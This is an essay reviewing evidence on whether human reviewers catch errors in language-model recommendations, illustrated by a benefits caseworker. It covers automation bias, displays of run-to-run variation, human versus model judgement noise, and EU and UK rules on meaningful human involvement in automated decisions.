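People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 US participants a model's answers to sets of 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), reported that participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy. Participants were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

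The participants were ordinary adults answering general questions, and models have improved since, so the gap may be a different size for a caseworker today. The effect of length is more likely to apply, because a refusal with three paragraphs of reasons looks more thorough than one with a single line, and a model can write three paragraphs for either recommendation.

A better model may also make its users less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI were less careful in evaluating résumés, and performed worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. If this is generally true, d falls as models improve, while the formula requires the ratio of d to f to rise.

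A heavy workload probably makes reviewers miss more errors, but there is little direct evidence of this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks most when their attention is under strain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure on pathologists, who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, 29 times to a right answer and 38 times to a wrong one. Switches to a wrong answer made up about 7 percent of assessments with or without time pressure, but under pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

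Neither result comes from observing reviewers through a whole day of approvals, when fatigue would show. A caseworker reviewing her sixtieth claim of the afternoon may behave quite differently from a pathologist in an experiment.

Automation bias may be weaker than the most striking experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The three studies that did find it in experts doing such tasks found much weaker effects. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since its readers were radiologists doing work very like their usual job.

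Motivation is a plausible explanation for the difference. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, and a caseworker whose manager counts closed claims has a similar incentive. I would not expect her professional knowledge to cancel that out, because an expert with no reason to look for errors may miss some that a careful person with less expertise would catch.

### Green's objection

According to Yorke's summary, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that still need evidence. A rule that a person must approve each decision assumes that the person will catch enough errors to matter. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality similarly says that in medicine, the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

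Green objects to concluding that a process is safe because it has a reviewer, when nobody has measured d or f for that reviewer and task. This objection can hold even when reviewers catch many errors. Spitzer's radiologists, for example, rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came without a ranked list.

Leaving reviewers' error rates unmeasured can also distort the tool's measured accuracy. In Nevada, for instance, the state workers' judgements determine whether the appeals tool meets its 90 percent target. Suppose those workers caught 40 percent of the wrong rulings and mistakenly rejected 2 percent of the right ones. A tool that was wrong on one appeal in five would then score 90.4 percent and pass, because every error the workers missed would count as a success.

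The best reply to Green is that people and models together can be more accurate than either alone when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were significantly more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because human and AI errors partly cancelled out. Adding a single AI model to a group of people noticeably improved the group's accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models.

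A caseworker who decides claims from the file might be right 80 percent of the time, and a model 90 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 2 percent of claims, and most of the other errors produce disagreements that someone can investigate. If she makes the model's mistake on 39 percent of the claims it gets wrong, roughly the rate among Cusacovich's unaided physicians, both are wrong on 3.9 percent, still well below the model's 10 percent error rate. But she and the model would disagree on 22 to 26 of every hundred claims, and somebody must resolve those disagreements correctly.

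In successful cases, the person tends to contribute something of her own. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-model pairs did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues can't say whether this caused the improvement. Two medical trials are consistent with this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians who could use a language model scored 76 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

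In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues then used the same cases with a system that compared the clinician's analysis with its own and criticised both. The 70 clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when they went first, and 75 percent without it. When clinicians went first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

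The AI alone still scored higher than the pair, and highest overall, though not significantly so. The AI's opinion also wasn't fully independent. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An office that wants an independent second opinion should keep the caseworker's decision out of the prompt.

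The evidence for mixed groups shows that people have something to add, but it does not justify a rule that merely requires their approval. A caseworker who reads a finished refusal and signs it may never form a separate judgement to contribute. Green's demand for evidence therefore applies fully to such a rule.

### What variation adds

Automation bias would exist even if a model gave the same answer every time. Most of the experiments above used fixed advice. Spitzer's radiologists, for example, saw stored outputs, so everyone in a group read the same text about a given patient. The claim that run-to-run variation makes review harder is therefore mostly an inference, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

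The best-supported finding is that reviewers become less watchful after good experience with an aid. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy rose and fell. A language model's variation may not keep a caseworker alert in the same way, because users of the variable aid could see it getting better and worse. The model can change its answer on individual claims while its overall accuracy stays the same, and the caseworker won't see any change unless the software shows her more than one answer. She may well become as trusting as she would with a model whose answers never varied.

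Her good experience is also weaker evidence than it feels. A model that is wrong on 2 percent of claims will get 50 in a row right about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If she approves a wrong refusal, she will probably learn of it only if the claimant appeals, so she will know of fewer errors than the tool has made.

Irregular errors may be harder to catch, but this is less certain. Suppose a hundred claims contain ten errors. If all ten were among twenty claims from self-employed people, a caseworker who knew this could find them in ten hours by spending half an hour on each of the twenty. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong, she would need fifty hours to check all hundred as thoroughly. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. Sediqin and colleagues found that a minority of tasks accounted for most of the variation, so a reviewer might learn which kinds of claim get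 unreliable answers even though she can't predict what the next answer will be.

An experiment could test this directly by having two groups of caseworkers review the same claims using tools with the same error rate. One tool would make errors only on a recognisable kind of claim, while the other would make them at random. After a few weeks, the researchers would compare d and f for the two groups. None of the trials described here made this comparison.

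## Does it help reviewers to see more than one answer?

An office that runs its model ten times on a claim could show the caseworker all ten results. If she saw seven refusals and three recommendations to pay, she would know that the refusal depended partly on chance, which she couldn't learn from a single run. In experiments, people who see conflicting answers tend to follow the model less often, but they don't reliably get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Seeing several answers that agree can make people miss more errors.

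### Two passages or three

In the first experiment of this kind, in 2024, researchers asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers took one passage of each kind from ChatGPT, edited both, and reworded them to make the rest, so the passages imitated repeated runs.

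Contradictions between passages lowered participants' ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their scores on a comprehension test by 0.13. Both effects are small, and the gain in comprehension appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. Comprehension improved with two contradictory passages but not significantly with three.

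Perhaps people read two conflicting passages more closely because there is no majority to follow, whereas with three they can choose the most common answer. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

Among participants whose initial answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer after reading a single passage or several that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. The split made people less likely to switch but no better at telling whether the AI was right, since 71 percent switched when the majority was right and 69 percent when it was wrong. Only 16 people started with the right answer and then saw a wrong majority, so these percentages are rough. A busy caseworker who sees a seven-to-three split might well go with the majority too.

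### Panels of advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested larger numbers of answers. In their main study, 260 people recruited on a Japanese platform each made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

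Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

How the advisers split mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases with three advisers where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

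| Task | Advisers' split | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

Unanimous advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. In panels of five, one dissenter cut how often participants switched to the majority's answer from 67 to 38 percent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent on the dating task. A three-to-two split didn't help on any of the three tasks, and participants' confidence fell significantly on two of them.

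Following a unanimous panel was often sensible in this experiment. The advisers were different models that made different mistakes, so their agreement was some evidence that they were right. Agreement among ten runs of one model is weaker evidence because all ten can repeat the same error.

### When agreement proves nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a model's advice when agreement between its answers doesn't indicate whether the advice is right. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had called the model three times for each car: with the photographs, with the technical details, and with both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half the participants also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined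 verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

Participants treated agreement as confirmation anyway. When the partial verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the partial verdicts conflicted, displaying them changed almost nothing. People rejected 46.2 percent of the wrong advice without the display and 46.7 percent with it.

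In the earlier formula for review, seeing agreement lowered both d, the share of errors corrected, and f, the share of right answers spoiled. The error rate on those cars fell from 37.5 to about 33.8 percent because people followed a model that was usually right. Approving every answer would have lowered it further, to 25 percent. A manager who looked only at accuracy might call this display a success, even though the people using it caught a third fewer of the model's errors.

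The experiment is less informative about conflict between partial verdicts. Since conflict didn't predict errors on these cars, participants had no reason to act on it, and the screen didn't show what it meant. The partial verdicts also came from different inputs, so their disagreement wasn't run-to-run variation. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict, explaining why they conflict, and telling the user how well conflict predicts mistakes, but they haven't yet tested these suggestions.

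### Marking doubt inside one answer

Showing doubt within a single answer takes less reading than showing several answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

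In the preregistered experiment that followed, 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Three of its 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs.

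Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. The contradictions may have helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, and the three questions with contradictions may have been easier. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also used a model called Theta and found that the consistency of its explanations affected how people rated them but not how accurately people answered.

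Links to sources did better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta.

| What Theta provided | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding links to a bare answer made people more likely to accept it when it was right and less likely to accept it when it was wrong. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people are presumably more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

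More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions using fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

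Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. The diagram didn't raise agreement, but it led people to check other sources less often. They opened links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent without it, and searched the web on 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. Accuracy ranged from 61.7 to 65.7 percent and didn't differ significantly between the groups. The displays also used different ways of calculating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the whole effect.

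A word can have low probability merely because a synonym would have done as well, and it helps a caseworker little to know that the model nearly wrote "earnings" instead of "income". The diagram can mislead her in a less obvious way. A well-organised account of the model's reasoning can feel like a check on the facts, so she might study it closely and never open the payslip.

A plain sentence of doubt worked better in an earlier experiment with 404 people. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." to half of a fictional search engine's medical answers. People agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The researchers placed the phrases without regard to whether an answer was right, so the phrases couldn't have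 shown people which answers were wrong. They may have made people more careful, and participants were free to look things up.

### The cost of distrust

That kind of general caution is most useful when the AI is often wrong, and half of that search engine's answers were. If a model is wrong on only 10 claims in 100, a caseworker who rejects more of its recommendations without distinguishing right from wrong overturns nine right answers for every error she corrects. A display of conflicting runs therefore has to show her which recommendations to check, as well as make her more cautious.

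People may also lose trust over differences that don't matter. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) gave 31 graduate students verbal-reasoning questions and a simulated chatbot whose answers varied in style. Some were long, some unstructured and some ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62), but their loss of trust didn't correlate with how accurately they answered. The study is small and tested differences in presentation, so it mostly suggests that an office should hide variation in wording from its reviewers.

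Reading takes time too. If each run on the claim comes with three paragraphs of reasons, ten runs produce thirty paragraphs, most of them repetitive. If an office displayed them all, its caseworkers would probably read the first and skim the rest.

### How far this applies to professionals

No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians, lawyers or caseworkers several runs of the same model on the same case. In the closest study, Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists a list of five diagnoses, which didn't significantly improve their accuracy. But that list was a single output, already ranked in order of preference.

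Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied a group much closer to the caseworker, nonprofit staff who help clients with food stamps and similar programmes. They asked how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects the accuracy of the staff, not whether variation between suggestions helps.

Most of the other participants were paid volunteers answering questions outside their work. In the Nobel experiment they weren't allowed to look anything up, so a person who saw both countries named could only guess which passage to believe. A caseworker can settle a conflict between runs by checking the payslip and the income rule, so seeing the conflict should be more useful to her. Mishra and colleagues did find that people who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. But a caseworker may see dozens of warnings a week, and none of these experiments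 followed people for long enough to show whether they would start ignoring the warnings.

A prompt to reflect may not help even trained professionals. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an extra step meant to help physicians judge when to trust a diagnostic AI. The ten physicians who used it got 41.5 percent of diagnoses right, and the ten who didn't got 46 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Their judgement about whether to trust the AI was correct only 61.5 percent of the time. Asking the caseworker "Do you trust this recommendation?" may not help either if nothing on the screen directs her to a fact she can check.

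### A screen for the caseworker's claim

Suppose the seven refusals compare the claimant's gross pay with the income limit, while the three recommendations to pay use her pay after tax. The ten answers then come down to one question about the rule, and the review screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|
| Where the runs part | "The runs use different figures for monthly income." |
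| Evidence for refusal | Gross pay of $2,150, with a link to that line of the payslip |
| Evidence for payment | Pay after tax of $1,820, with a link to that line of the payslip |
| Source to check | "Which figure does the income rule use?", with a link to the rule |
| The split | Seven runs recommend refusal and three recommend payment |

The split among the answers comes last because the majority may sway the reviewer before she has read the rule. The software could even hide the split until she has recorded which figure applies. Nobody seems to have tested this order, but it would prevent her from settling the question by choosing the most common answer.

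Finding where the runs disagree is harder than counting their recommendations. The office could use another language model to summarise the differences, but that summary might be wrong too. A safer method would be to have every run fill in the same fields, such as the income figure, its source and the limit applied, so that ordinary software can compare them. The caseworker would still need access to the full file, because all ten runs might have missed the same document.

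When the runs agree, the screen should show the recommendation and its evidence without a reassuring "10 out of 10". Hiding the count won't fully solve the problem, because she will soon learn that no warning means the runs agreed. So the link to the income rule should appear on every claim, and the office will still need its random checks of unanimous claims.

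## Are people more consistent than models?

A defender of the benefits office could object that people vary too. Ten caseworkers given the same claim might also split seven to three, as the model's ten runs did, and nobody proposes getting rid of caseworkers for that reason. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

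Variation alone can't disqualify a model. We have to measure whether it varies more than the people it would replace, and the answer depends on which kind of human variation we measure.

### Bias and noise

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein picture teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots cluster away from the bull's-eye and noisy if they scatter. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defined noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments", and Kahneman defined bias as the average error.

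When the judgement is a number, the two combine in a standard formula, in which noise is the standard deviation of the judgements:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an insurer's underwriters quote $100 too much on average, with a standard deviation of $300. Averaging 12 independent quotes cuts the noise to about $87 (300/√12) but leaves the $100 bias unchanged. Kahneman uses the same example of 12 underwriters in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Averaging a model's answers over repeated runs can likewise reduce run-to-run variation, but stable errors remain.

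*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, explains the three sources of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. Each has a rough counterpart in a model.

| Kind of noise | Among caseworkers | Among models |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One caseworker refuses more claims than her colleagues | One model or prompt is stricter overall |
| Pattern | Two equally strict caseworkers disagree about self-employed claimants | Two models or prompts differ on certain kinds of claim |
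| Occasion | One caseworker decides the same claim differently on Monday and Friday | Run-to-run variation |

To test whether a model is a steadier judge than a person, we should compare its reruns with one person's repeated judgements. But a claimant whose file could go to any of forty caseworkers is exposed to all three kinds of noise. Using one model with one prompt removes the first two, so an office's decisions could depend less on luck even if the model were no steadier than an individual caseworker.

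### How much people vary

At one insurance company, according to strategy+business, the median difference between two underwriters' premiums for the same customer was 55 percent, and between two claims adjusters' estimates it was 43 percent. Executives had expected about 10 percent. Quotes of $7,250 and $12,750, for example, differ by 55 percent of their average.

People also contradict themselves. Kahneman and colleagues report that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.61. Software developers who estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71 percent on average.

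Some of the best evidence on disagreement between groups of people comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 36 percent. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, but only 22 papers were accepted by both, so rerunning the process would have replaced about half the papers at the conference.

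The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided each 2014 reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general strictness (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Differences in strictness therefore explain little of the variation. After the chairs had corrected for strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from reviewers' particular opinions.

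How much people or models vary depends on the task, and on some tasks people hardly vary at all. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers written by language models, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967.

### Models in the reviewer's chair

Two studies from 2026 asked models to review research papers and reached opposite conclusions about their consistency.

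In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based their test on the NeurIPS experiments, using o1 and o3 from OpenAI and two Gemini 2.5 models from Google. The models compared papers in pairs, a chess-style rating system turned the results into a ranking, and the top quarter counted as accepted. Two rounds with the same model, or with two models from the same developer, disagreed less often than the human committees had, but some pairs of models from different developers disagreed more often than random choice would.

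In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had models score 984 papers on language technology from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Four open-weight models scored every paper three times with each prompt. For 40.5 percent of papers, the three scores were not all the same, and Hatzel and colleagues concluded that individual reviews were too unstable to be reliable.

Much of this conflict comes from what each study counted as a change. Hatzel and colleagues counted any change on a nine-point scale, even half a point, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted only papers that crossed the line between acceptance and rejection. The scores varied by more than half a point for 22.1 percent of papers. Three runs also have more chances to differ than the two that Zhao and colleagues compared. The ranking in *APRES* used paired comparisons as well, which probably evened out some of the variation a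 single score would have shown.

Changing the prompt made a larger difference than rerunning the models did. In *Review Arcade*, the models' average distance from the human scores changed by about 0.02 points between runs but by up to 0.25 points between prompts. The interface can matter too. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found that models rated metaphors very consistently through the developer interface, where the researchers could control the temperature, but less consistently through the ChatGPT website.

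None of these models was much more accurate than a rule that gives every paper the same score. In *Review Arcade*, a fixed score of 2.5 missed the average human score by 0.68 points, while the most accurate combination of model and prompt missed it by 0.65.

### Choosing a fair human baseline

A comparison can favour the model or the person because the two figures measure different things. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of runs went against a model's majority verdict, so its consistency with itself was about 86 percent. Yagubyan compares this with earlier studies that measured how often different human judges agreed with each other, which was 81 or 66 percent of the time.

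But the model's figure compares it with itself, while the human figures compare different people. The figure also measures agreement with the majority, which is more common than agreement between two single runs. If 14 percent of runs on a question go against the majority, two random runs will disagree about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Disagreement between the two models is closer to disagreement between people, and they preferred the same answer on only 76 percent of questions. Both models are old, and Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so newer models judging clearer cases might do much better.

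He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined a similar mismatch in studies of software engineering. In one study, GPT-4 and six people rated how well programmers had explained the reasons for changes to their code. Agreement was measured on a scale from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.75, and the people's agreement with one another was 0.69. These figures are not directly comparable, because a median is steadier than any single person's rating and therefore easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

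Comparing models with people only on cases where the people disagreed also gives the models a false advantage. The cases were selected for poor agreement among those people, so almost any other rater will look better. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters. When He and colleagues put a person in the model's place, that person also appeared to beat the raters, by a wider margin. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement over the older models.

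Pooling ratings can produce the opposite result. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) averaged 12 ratings of language learners' replies, from three models with four prompts each, and found that the average agreed with trained raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. This doesn't show that a single run would agree as well. Human ratings in the same study also became more reliable when pooled, from 0.69 for one rater to 0.87 for the average of three.

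### When the question itself is unclear

Sometimes judges disagree because the question has more than one defensible answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 14 published political science studies. The three researchers classified 100 texts from each study without discussing them, and gave 13 models the same instructions. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their agreement with each other was 0.61, on the same kind of scale as before, and their agreement with each model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, their agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and their agreement with the models fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

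The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided the people. In the first group of studies, two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8 percent of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25 percent of the time when they were split. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the disputed texts. Variation between repeated runs of a single model can also signal that a text is ambiguous, but less reliably.

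Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. This is good evidence that unclear instructions had caused much of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that models are as good as expert coders, because the researchers had no training or practice on these tasks, and a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

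Suppose the income rule for the caseworker's claim doesn't specify whether to count pay before or after tax. The seven-to-three split would then reflect a gap in the rule, and ten caseworkers might well split too. The office should clarify the rule before it attributes the split to the model. If the rule plainly specifies gross pay, the three recommendations to pay are mistakes. Having several caseworkers review the file separately would help the office tell which is the case.

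Some weaknesses that people and models share do not come from ambiguous questions. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared experts and models on disability assessments. In both groups, ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly related to how often the assessors granted benefits. A benefits office could not justify this weakness in its model by saying that its staff were no better.

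### A mistake in every office at once

Suppose a hundred offices, each with one caseworker, start applying a new income rule that any reader, human or model, has a 10 percent chance of misreading. If the caseworkers read it independently, about ten will get it wrong. If the offices all use one model that reads the rule the same way every time, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them get it wrong, and otherwise none do.

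The expected number of wrong offices is ten in both cases, but the consequences differ. When only ten offices misread the rule, somebody may notice that they refuse claims that the others pay, and a claimant who gets a second opinion elsewhere will probably get the right answer. When all hundred make the same mistake, there is no difference to notice, and a second opinion from the same model repeats it. Cortes and Lawrence make a related point about peer review: if errors are inevitable, some variation may keep one type of paper from losing out every time. (A shared mistake does have one advantage, which is that a single correction can fix it everywhere.)

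Some evidence suggests that models judge more alike than people do. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models agreed with one another more than human raters did on eight of nine questions about comments, such as whether a comment was insulting. Models that agree can still all lean in the same direction. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found that most models were fairly consistent when they marked the same student work more than once. But every model marked more generously on average than the human raters, so using several models would not have removed that difference.

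People's errors aren't fully independent either. Caseworkers learn from the same manual and may misread the same badly designed form.

### Questioning a person, rerunning a model

A claimant can ask a caseworker to explain a refusal, and the caseworker's employer can retrain or discipline her. A model can also produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it responsible, so the people who chose and used it must be held accountable.

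Questioning people doesn't always settle who was right. After the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS asked senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 percent of responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. Their answers were still useful because they separated borderline papers from those where one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

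A model's consistency is much easier to measure than a person's. Yagubyan's main experiment used 8,700 calls to the two models, while a caseworker who saw the same claim 50 times would soon remember her first answer. Researchers testing a person's consistency have to wait between repeats, disguise the repeated cases, or both. Rerunning a model also lets an office average out noise at little cost. In Yagubyan's study, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time, but for the least stable questions even 50 weren't enough.

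The objection therefore rules out rejecting a model merely because its answers vary. It may even be a reason to prefer the model in an office whose caseworkers often disagree, provided the model's answers are at least as accurate and its mistakes no more harmful. But it doesn't help a caseworker decide whether to sign a particular refusal, because she can't tell from her colleagues' inconsistency whether that refusal is right.

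## What do laws and official guidance require of human review?

Most legal rules on human review concern whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to overrule the software, and whether she really considers the case. Other rules require the software to be accurate and to perform consistently. The main EU and UK provisions set no figure for how often two runs on the same case should agree, so it is unclear whether an office that has never run its model twice on a case has done enough.

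The caseworker's duties depend on where she works. European law doesn't govern a state agency in Nevada, so we will assume she does the same job in an EU country or the UK.

### When a signature counts as a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as a decision to refuse them a benefit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that organisations making such decisions must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. An organisation can avoid these duties by showing that a person made the decision.

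A signature alone doesn't show that a person meaningfully reviewed a decision. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. According to that summary, reviewers must check the system's recommendation and have a real influence on the decision, including the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. They should not "routinely" apply what the system recommends.

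The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would have been unable to explain the score.

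The ruling concerned two separate organisations, so it is less certain to apply to an office that both runs the model and employs the reviewer. But by the same reasoning, a court might treat the model's recommendation as the decision if caseworkers sign off on almost every one. Nobody knows how often they would have to disagree to prevent this.

In the best-known recent penalty, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review, and that Uber has appealed. Because the case involved no reviewers, it doesn't help clarify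 what the law requires of human review.

### The UK's new rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

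Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says to consider whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A reviewer who simply applies the system's result without properly considering whether it is appropriate isn't meaningfully involved.

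The ICO applied this test to recruitment tools that score job candidates. Most employers said the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager looks closely at candidates the software rates green but only glances at those it rates red before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score. By contrast, a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score and responses alongside other material, such as CVs, is meaningfully involved.

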